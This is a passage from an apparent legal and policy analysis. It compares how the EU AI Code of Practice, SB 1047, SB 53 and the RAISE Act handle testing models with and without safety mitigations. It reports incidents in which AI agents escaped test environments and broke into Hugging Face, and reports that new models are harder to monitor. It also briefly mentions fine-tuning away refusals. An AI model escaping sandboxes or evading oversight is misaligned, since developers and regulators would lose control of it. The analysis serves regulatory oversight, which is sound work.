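- all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding those risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation;
- how scores compare across versions of the model and across test settings, and with human scores where these apply;
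- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the AI Office asks for them;
- all its safety mitigations, how they meet the Code's requirements, including robustness against attack, and their limitations.

The random samples help the AI Office see why a model got its score. Suppose a model scores 20% on a set of chemistry questions. If three of the five sampled answers are refusals, the score probably understates the model's ability. If all five are incorrect attempts to answer, the score is more likely to reflect a real lack of ability. Five samples are too few to establish how often the model refuses or answers incorrectly, but they may give the AI Office reason to ask for a larger set.

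The comparison of risks can be imprecise. Under Measure 3.4, developers may express an estimate of risk as a probability, a position on a grid or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". A report could therefore meet the comparison requirement with two words, much like the two grades in OpenAI's 2023 Scorecard. Developers must also supply all relevant results, which should let the AI Office see what those words mean. But the Office can compare scores across versions only if the developer tested more than one version.

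### Whether "fully elicited" means "unmitigated"

The Code's second draft was clearer on this point, as it called for an account of risk "both with and without" mitigations. In the final text, "with the model fully elicited" replaces "without". The drafters described their work on the intervening third draft as mainly streamlining, clarifying and simplifying, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so the change of wording may not reflect a decision to drop the unmitigated test.

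But removing mitigations changes the model or the system around it, whereas elicitation is work that testers do to draw out the model's abilities, which they can do with every mitigation in place. A developer might compare its product in ordinary use with the same product under determined attack, and call the latter "fully elicited".

On this narrow reading, the developer in the previous section's invented example would report the 9% harmful success in ordinary use and the 28% under attack, but not the 72% without mitigations, so the AI Office would still not know what someone could do with stolen weights.

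Other parts of the *Safety & Security Chapter* make the narrow reading hard to defend. Its glossary defines elicitation as work to measure the "full range" of what a model can probably be brought to do, and a model that refuses a question it could have answered hasn't shown that range. Appendix 3.4 calls for enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that would artificially lower an estimate of ability, which makes sense only if refusals interfere with the measurement. The same appendix gives testers access to a helpful-only version, which they would seem not to need if they could elicit the model fully without it.

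The glossary's definition of "model" also supports the broader reading. In risk assessment, the word generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced versions, widely used versions, and counterparts of the most advanced versions that have few or no mitigations. If "the model" includes an unmitigated version, a developer that never tests that version has not fully elicited the model.

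The comparison also covers security mitigations, which protect the weights from theft. To estimate the risk without them, a developer has to consider someone who has the weights and can fine-tune the model to stop refusing. Jailbreak tests on the developer's servers don't measure what that person could do.

Still, the Code does not include Bowen and colleagues' rule that a developer with no unmitigated version must make a helpful-only one. The words "if it exists" in Appendix 3.4 do not require this, and "as appropriate" gives the developer some discretion over access. Under the glossary, the meaning of "model" also depends on "the context". A developer without a helpful-only version could test the least mitigated one it has, which might still refuse many requests. The AI Office could object that the developer should have used fine-tuning, since Appendix 3.2 lists it as a way to elicit abilities,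 but that list consists of examples.

The better interpretation of "fully elicited" is that the developer tests the model with mitigations removed as far as reasonably possible. A company that wanted to avoid this test could argue for a different reading, but much of the rest of the chapter would count against it. The second draft left no room for such an argument.

### What the public sees

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their mitigations.

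| Item | Model Report to the AI Office | Public summary, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with mitigations and with full elicitation | Comparison required | High-level description of the assessment's results |
| Evaluation scores | All relevant results, with methods | No scores required |
| Samples of the model's answers | At least five per relevant evaluation | None required |
| Safety mitigations | All of them, with their limitations | High-level description |
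| Outside evaluators' reports | Any available, subject to confidentiality | None required |

The developer makes the first judgment about whether publishing a summary is "necessary", and that word is broad enough to support arguments for and against publication. A company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publication would add nothing to safety. Outside researchers could answer that they can't find errors in results they haven't seen.

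The summary might reveal whether the model has crossed an ability threshold, which is the minimum that Bowen and colleagues want every company to publish. But a high-level description could also state that the risks are acceptable without revealing whether this is because the model is weak or because its mitigations are strong. Readers could not then tell which row of Bowen and colleagues' table the model belongs in.

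Confidentiality also limits how the AI Office can use what it learns. Under Article 55, the Act's confidentiality rules cover the documents the Office obtains, including trade secrets. The Office can spot a model whose mitigations hide a serious danger, but it can't simply publish the company's file to warn others.

### Exemptions and delays

Several provisions reduce or postpone what a developer must do. The broadest applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The developer of such a model doesn't have to publish a summary, update the Model Report every six months, or get the outside evaluations that the Code otherwise calls for before and after launch. The developer must still run its own evaluations and send a Model Report that justifies using the exemption.

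To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight tests of general and risk-specific ability, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any change in abilities, tendencies or mitigations that would materially raise the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could meet these conditions, but a new model that advances the frontier shouldn't be able to.

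This test has two weaknesses. First, a reference model can be any model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, if the developer knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through the Code's assessment, so the AI Office may have no before-and-after results for it.

The glossary also says that "model" means a single version when a developer compares two models, but it doesn't specify which version. If a developer compared two mitigated versions, frequent refusals could lower the new model's score and make it look no more capable than the old one. The rules on elicitation should prevent this, because they also apply to these tests. If they didn't prevent it, only the company and the AI Office could notice.

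The full Model Report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, though the Code doesn't require the AI Office's approval before launch. A signatory can deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must supply an interim report explaining why it judged the risks acceptable. The interim report doesn't have to contain the evaluation results or the comparison required by Measure 7.3, so customers may be using a model for up to three weeks before the Office receives the evidence for the developer's judgment.

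Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may give less detail in the Model Report to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary. The text does not prevent them from omitting the comparison of evaluations before and after mitigation, even though a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. Few such companies train models above the computing threshold today, but the allowance will matter more if the number of models above it grows as the drafters predicted.

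A developer must update its report if it has reason to think that its justification for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. This should cover loosening the filters on an existing product, at least where doing so materially undermines the original justification.

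### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now require information, evaluate a model itself and restrict access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler or 29 August according to Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

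In November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had asked the largest companies what safety measures they had in place, how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models on the market, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. Her description doesn't mention which versions the companies had tested, though for signatories that information should already be in their Model Reports. All the companies had replied by then and her staff were analysing the answers, Virkkunen said in an interview in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

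The Commission had meanwhile turned its attention to the incidents in which models escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

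On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and what had happened in Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Both companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

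A regulator that depends on developers' reports will miss a break-in by a model if the developer misses it. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must later analyse the cause, including any mitigation that failed or was circumvented. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

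In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet penalized either company.

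In an open letter to EU leaders, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results, as Uuk reports. The Code's drafters had called in 2025 for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient.

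### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

The incidents also raise the question of whether the Act governs how developers run pre-mitigation evaluations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the Act applies only to models already on the market. If they are right, a developer must report the results of a dangerous test when it launches a model, but the Act doesn't govern how it runs the test.

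The Act's text supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development. The two could be reconciled by applying the duty to the development of models that eventually reach the market, but a regulator would then not know until launch whether the duty had applied. The exclusion is less useful to a company that switches off the mitigations on a model it already sells in the EU, because that model is already on the market.

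According to a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico, the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but considers the Act applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. People who spoke to Bloomberg said regulators could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions for research. Under either interpretation, the Commission would step in after a test had gone wrong.

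The Code requires some precautions during evaluations. Signatories must take appropriate security measures when they give evaluators greater access to a model. They must also use sandboxes, which are isolated software environments, to reduce the risk that a model will copy itself out. These rules mainly guard against theft of the weights and attempts by the model to escape. They don't specifically require anyone to monitor a model's reasoning during an evaluation, which OpenAI had failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

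### Revising the Code

The Code's drafters expected it to become outdated quickly. When they finished it, they urged the Commission to set up regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in July 2027. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews on how to comply as the technology changes.

Guidance from the AI Office could settle what "fully elicited" means without redrafting the Code, because signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with such guidance. The Office could state that the comparison in Measure 7.3 must include results from a helpful-only version of the model, and that a developer without one must make it. A harmonised standard could define the test even more precisely, and companies that follow it would have a legal presumption of compliance, which the Code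 doesn't give them.

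## Safety protocols and test records in California's SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, required a developer to write down how it would test a model, follow that plan and keep the results on file. Signatories of the EU's Code, by contrast, send their test results to a regulator. Neither bill explicitly required a test with mitigations removed, though SB 1047 came closer than its critics have suggested, and neither gave outsiders a clear right to see the results.

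### What SB 1047 required

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. In June 2024, the computing threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any existing model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

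Before training a model, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol. It had to identify a testing procedure and describe in detail how that procedure dealt with later changes to the model. It also had to state its requirements precisely enough for a third party to check whether the developer had met them. The developer then had to follow the protocol as written.

An earlier draft of SB 1047 would have required developers to specify their tests before training. Calvin, a lawyer at one of the organisations sponsoring the bill, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing is often iterative and that developers might not know in advance which tests they would need. The final text therefore required them to record specific tests before deployment.

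At that point, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". It had to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. The duty to record applied only "as and when reasonably possible", which gave developers some room to excuse gaps in the records. The developer also had to take reasonable care to add appropriate mitigations, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

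These duties also applied before internal use, unless the company used the model only for training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that gave its staff a new model for ordinary work weeks before launch would have had to assess it first.

### Which version the developer had to test

Bowen and colleagues correctly write that SB 1047 "did not explicitly require" both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results. But they quote only a general clause about taking "other appropriate measures", and the more specific clauses on testing came closer to their standard.

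SB 1047 defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, and its examples included fine-tuning, adding tools and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". The protocol had to describe in detail how the testing procedure assessed the risks of such modifications. A developer that tested only its finished product, with every refusal in place, would have had little to include in this description. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states the duty more strongly, saying that the tests must account for someone modifying the model to make it more dangerous.

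The assessment before release pointed the same way, since it asked what the model was capable of and refusal training doesn't remove an ability.

However, the testing procedure had to take mitigations into account "as appropriate". A developer could have cited those words to justify testing only the mitigated model and estimating how much worse an unmitigated one would be. The bill required developers to assess the risk from modification but didn't say they had to modify the model to do so. It also didn't explicitly require developers to measure refusals or test them against jailbreaks, although they had to re-evaluate their mitigations every year.

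The first versions of the bill were stricter about what a model could do without mitigations. The March 2024 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyses, treated a model as having a "hazardous capability" even if the capability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. A developer that couldn't rule out hazardous capabilities before training had to test for them afterwards. If the model passed, the developer had to send its methods and results to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

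That draft would have given the state test results, but mainly for models that passed. A developer whose model failed would have had to certify each year that it was complying and give details of the risks.

The Assembly committee removed the term "hazardous capability" in June to simplify the bill, which had used it alongside "critical harm". It also removed an exemption for models that developers could show in advance had no such capability. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers would have to judge a model's abilities before they were allowed to train it. Both changes had sensible reasons, but the final bill no longer stated that a model counts as having an ability if experts can bring it out by modifying the model.

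### Responsibility for modified copies

SB 1047 would also have required developers to assess the risk from "covered model derivatives", which included copies altered by other people. For an open-weight model, this meant anticipating changes the developer might never see.

The Assembly committee doubted that developers could do this. Under the draft it examined, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for the original training. The committee contrasted this with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. No developer could test every modification possible within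 that range.

A developer can still test the easiest and most obvious modification, which is to fine-tune away the model's refusals. Bowen and colleagues did this fine-tuning with 55 examples. Testing a helpful-only model covers much of the same risk, so the rules on modified copies gave developers a strong practical reason to do it.

The final wording weakened that reason, apparently through a drafting error. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy whose refusals someone had removed for a few hundred dollars would not have counted. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, since their summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version. The protocol's duty to assess post-training modifications had no minimum cost and would still have applied.

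### What reasonable care and the Board could have added

Several of the bill's duties required "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law. The August amendments had replaced the stricter "reasonable assurance" with this standard. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider how rigorously the developer had investigated and documented the risks, and whether its protocol was better or worse than those of companies with comparable models.

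Suppose a developer had tested only its mitigated model, and someone then stole the weights, removed the refusals and caused a disaster. California's attorney general could have argued that a careful company would have tested a helpful-only version, as OpenAI had promised to do in 2023. The developer could have replied that most of its competitors didn't test one, and Bowen and colleagues' survey would have supported that claim. The standard would have become stricter as industry practice improved, but only fear of a lawsuit gave a company reason to improve before its competitors did.

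A company that merely kept poor test records would also have faced little threat of a lawsuit. After the August amendments, the attorney general could seek fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Los Angeles Times (2024) reports that Anthropic had asked in July for a bill focused on responsibility for catastrophes instead of enforcement before any harm. Courts could still issue injunctions, and Anthropic (2024) objected in August that the attorney general could seek one before harm occurred. Calvin considered that risk small, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

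Bowen and colleagues suggest that guidance from the proposed Board of Frontier Models might eventually have required evaluations both before and after mitigation. The Board would have had nine members, including experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. Under the bill, the state's Government Operations Agency would have written the guidance by January 2027, subject to the Board's approval. The guidance could have included "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties, which is broad enough to cover a recommendation to test with and without mitigations.

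But developers only had to "consider" this guidance, and the sponsors' summary calls it voluntary. A developer that ignored it would have had more trouble proving reasonable care after an accident, but testing only one version would not by itself have broken the law.

The agency's rules for auditors, by contrast, would have been binding. From 2026, developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that Anthropic was concerned about the agency's power over these auditors. The agency might have used that power to make auditors check whether a developer had tested its model before or after mitigation. It probably could not have required developers to do both, because the bill limited the rules to the integrity, independence, efficiency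 and effectiveness of audits.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message contains no objection to safety testing or to keeping test records.

He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions without considering whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

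The first point concerns a real gap, since SB 1047 required no assessment of a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million to train. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold. The second point is weaker for misuse, because a general chatbot used for homework can contain the same knowledge of chemistry as one used in a laboratory, and a developer would find this out by testing the model itself.

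Newsom's other main complaint was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. SB 1047 already required developers to consider the institute's guidance and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a press release issued with the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" and said leading AI experts had helped write it. He also argued that companies' voluntary commitments to monitor and reduce risks are unenforceable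 and "rarely work out well for the public".

Wiener's second argument is strong when applied to testing, because a company can stop a voluntary evaluation whenever it likes. He did not answer the objection about smaller models. Neither he nor Newsom mentioned that the bill would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Every covered developer would have had records of repeatable tests, although the state would not have had automatic access to them.

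Newsom then convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. A narrower bill, SB 53, followed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as a light-touch approach focused on transparency.

### The RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it

New York's legislature passed its own bill that same month. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) closely resembled SB 1047, with the same 10^26 threshold and nearly the same wording on test records. It also covered some cheaper models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a frontier model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. This partly addressed Newsom's objection, though a small model trained independently was still exempt.

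Before deploying a model, a large developer had to implement a safety and security protocol that described its testing procedure in detail. The procedure had to evaluate whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also had to evaluate whether that risk could increase if the model were misused, modified, run with more computing power or combined with other software.

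This list comes close to requiring elicitation, which often relies on extra computing power and tools. "Modified" would naturally include fine-tuning away refusals. Unlike SB 1047, however, the RAISE Act didn't mention removing mitigations. It also had no separate duty to assess a model's capabilities. Developers had to test only because they had to implement a protocol that contained a testing procedure. Gluck concludes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the bill offered little detail on which tests were necessary or how to conduct them.

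The developer also had to put appropriate mitigations in place and could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A developer relying on refusals and filters to reduce the risk would have needed some evidence that they worked, but the bill didn't specify what kind, such as a compliance rate or a robustness test.

The RAISE Act had stricter penalties than SB 1047. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones without showing that anyone had been harmed, so a developer could have been fined just for failing to keep its test records.

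The first RAISE Act had weaker outside checks than SB 1047. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill referred to audit reports, but the version that passed does not. It also didn't require developers to send officials an annual statement about their assessments.

Both bills let a developer evaluate an unmitigated model before completing the duties for release. They required the developer to report an incident during testing to the state within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Listed incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would arguably have qualified.

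The RAISE Act became law on 19 December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025), but a later amendment from the Senate repealed and replaced its text.

### Keeping, showing and publishing a result

A law can make a developer keep a test result, show it to officials who ask, or publish it. The requirement determines who would learn, for example, that the helpful-only version of the invented model in the earlier worked example gave a correct and usable answer to 72% of dangerous requests.

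A developer required to retain its test records would store the 72% result with the questions, prompts and scoring method. It would also have to record which version of the model it tested, since nobody could repeat the test otherwise. But the file stays with the company and matters mainly after an accident, when a court wants to know what the company knew.

Disclosure on request lets an official see a document if the official asks for it and the law covers it. Both bills gave the attorney general this right over the full protocol. The protocol might show that the company planned to test a helpful-only version and treat any score above 50% as dangerous. It need not contain the 72% score, since a protocol describes the procedure and the company would normally write it before running the test. Neither bill explicitly let the attorney general request the test records, though a lawsuit might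 have led to their disclosure.

Both bills required the company to publish its protocol, with redactions for reasons such as public safety and trade secrets, but neither required it to publish the 72% score. Publishing the score would let outside researchers compare it with other companies' figures and question how the company had obtained it.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
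| The developer keeps | Tests and results, including the 72% | Tests and results, including the 72% |
| Officials can request | Full protocol and full audit report | Protocol, with only the redactions that federal law requires |
| Officials receive without asking | Redacted protocol and audit report; a compliance statement with the outcome of the assessment | Redacted protocol |
| The public can read | Redacted protocol and audit report | Redacted protocol |

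The compliance statement was SB 1047's main advantage here. The bill required a senior officer to sign one within 30 days of a model's release and every year afterwards. It had to include the outcome of the capability assessment and an estimate of the risk that following the protocol would not prevent critical harm. The attorney general would have learned that the model could materially enable such harm, but not necessarily that it had scored 72%. The bill exempted protocols and audit reports from California's public records law but not compliance statements, so journalists might have been able to obtain the statements unless another exemption applied.

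In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote that "we" would get to examine and replicate the safety test results. But the bill required only that records be detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and it gave the public no right to read those records.

A duty to keep results can also discourage a company from producing them. A stored compliance rate of 72% for the unmitigated model would help a prosecutor show that the company knew of the danger. If the company had tested only the mitigated model, the worst result on file would be 12%. SB 1047 partly offset this incentive by including the rigour of a developer's investigation among the factors relevant to reasonable care. The RAISE Act had no such list. An explicit duty to test the unmitigated model would have left companies no choice about whether to run that test.

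To repeat the test and check the 72%, a third party would have needed the helpful-only model as well as the records, and neither bill required the developer to provide the model.

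## Published risk summaries in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have made developers keep detailed test records that few outsiders could read. California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead make the largest developers publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a frontier model, without requiring them to keep the underlying records. Neither law requires developers to test the model both with and without mitigations, or to say which version they tested. A developer that promises both tests in its published framework must carry them out, but it can later withdraw the promise.

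### Who has to report

SB 53 created California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, and most of the act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

The final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that trained such a model is a "frontier developer", and it is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

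Only large frontier developers have to report on risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models, such as release dates and intended uses. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore release a very capable model without telling anyone what dangerous abilities the model has. SB 1047 would have covered such a company if the company had spent enough on training. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed.

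"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

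The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This could give a developer a reason to leave some ability tests out of its report. For example, multiple-choice chemistry tests mostly measure factual knowledge, so a developer might argue that a high score shows no catastrophic risk if the same facts are in textbooks.

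Large frontier developers report through three channels:

| Channel | When | What it covers | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Always public; the developer reviews it at least once a year | How the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report | By the time the developer deploys a new or substantially modified model | Summaries of the risk assessments for that model and their results | Anyone, apart from redactions |
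| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services |

### Whether the framework implies two tests

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. Four of them bear directly on testing and mitigation:

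- setting and assessing thresholds to identify "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk";
- applying mitigations "based on the results of assessments" made under those thresholds;
- reviewing "assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
- using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risk and "the effectiveness of mitigations".

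The order of these steps suggests two tests, one before mitigation and one after. A developer that bases its mitigations on a capability assessment has to do the assessment first. If it assessed the finished product instead, refusals could hide the abilities that made mitigations necessary. The developer later judges whether the mitigations are adequate, which is hard to do without checking how the mitigated model responds to dangerous requests.

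The definition of catastrophic risk also supports this reading because it covers risk from a developer's "storage" of a model as well as from its deployment. A test of the finished product would show little about what someone could do with weights stolen from storage.

However, the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" these steps, and SB 53 doesn't define an assessment or say that one must include a test. A developer could assess capability by comparing a model's general benchmark scores with those of earlier models, then review its mitigations by having a committee read a description of them. It could also run its capability tests on a version that already refuses dangerous requests, find nothing alarming and conclude that the model needs no further mitigations. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to remove the refusals before testing, and the developer sets its own thresholds.

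The second reading fits the wording better. SB 53 assumes that a developer will judge ability and mitigations separately, but lets it decide what evidence each judgment needs. An earlier version would have required developers to publish their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill digests collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). That version would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, with a high-level summary of each sent to the attorney general. Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill.

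### When a company's own promise becomes binding

A developer that promises specific tests in its framework has to run them, or the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, provides for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. A company that put this provision in its SB 53 framework and then tested only the finished product would break the law, but it could comply with the same testing if its framework promised only "appropriate evaluations."

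This gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible. They can also change their promises, as long as they publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require anyone to approve the change. A company could drop its pre-mitigation tests just before launching a model and explain the decision a few weeks later, though outsiders could then see the change and criticise it.

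The framework must also cover how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If testing models both before and after mitigation became a consensus practice, or if developers widely adopted a reporting standard such as STREAM, a company would have to address that practice or standard in its framework. It could arguably still comply by explaining that it follows the practice or standard only in part.

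### What the transparency report can leave out

The framework describes a company's general approach, and the transparency report covers a particular model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model" under the framework, "the results of those assessments", how far third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps it took to fulfil the framework.

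SB 53 doesn't require the summaries to specify which version of the model the developer tested, how it ran the tests or what the model scored. The invented model has a 72% success rate before mitigation, a 12% compliance rate after it and a 30% chance that a jailbreak overcomes a refusal. Its developer could write that it had assessed chemical weapons risk under its framework, found the risk acceptable with mitigations in place and involved one outside evaluator. This would arguably satisfy the law without revealing any of the three figures. A developer that published all three would get no legal benefit, although SB 53 "encourages" disclosures that match or exceed best practice.

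A court might expect more than a statement that a model is safe. The law lists assessments and results separately, so a developer should have to summarise both what it did and what it found, and such a statement would cover at most the second. But the summary of what it did could be as short as "expert red-teaming and automated tests", which would not tell readers which version of the model was tested.

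In their findings, the legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but they set no format for it. A developer may put the required information in a larger document, such as a system card, but that document must still include the required summaries. This is sensible, since companies were already publishing system cards and a second document would mostly repeat them. However, each company can arrange and word the information differently, which makes it hard to compare models.

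The summaries also cover only assessments that the developer makes under its framework. If a research team tests a helpful-only version for its own purposes, the company could argue that it doesn't have to report the result. The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a company can send an unmitigated version to outside testers without publishing anything about it.

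A substantially modified model needs a new report, and the developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether a modification is substantial. If a company loosened the filters on an existing product so that it answered many more dangerous questions, the company might say that it hadn't modified the frontier model, because the filters are often separate models. The old report would then stay online even though it relied on an outdated measure of how often the product answers such questions.

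Despite these weaknesses, SB 53 always requires large developers to publish a summary by the day they deploy a model, whereas the EU's Code doesn't guarantee that the public will get one. However, no California agency routinely receives anything comparable to the Model Report that goes to the EU's AI Office.

### Redactions and missing records

Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

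Of the grounds for withholding information, trade secrecy is probably the easiest to interpret too broadly. A company could plausibly claim that its best elicitation methods are commercially valuable, but it would have more trouble claiming this about the name of the model version it tested or the number of questions it asked.

However, a developer doesn't have to include the 72% in its summary. If it leaves the figure out, it has no redaction to explain, and SB 53 doesn't require it to keep a record of the figure. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep such a record and give the attorney general access to the full safety protocol. SB 53 gives the attorney general no similar right to see an unredacted framework or transparency report, so the office can rely only on general investigative powers such as subpoenas.

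### Summaries of risk from internal use

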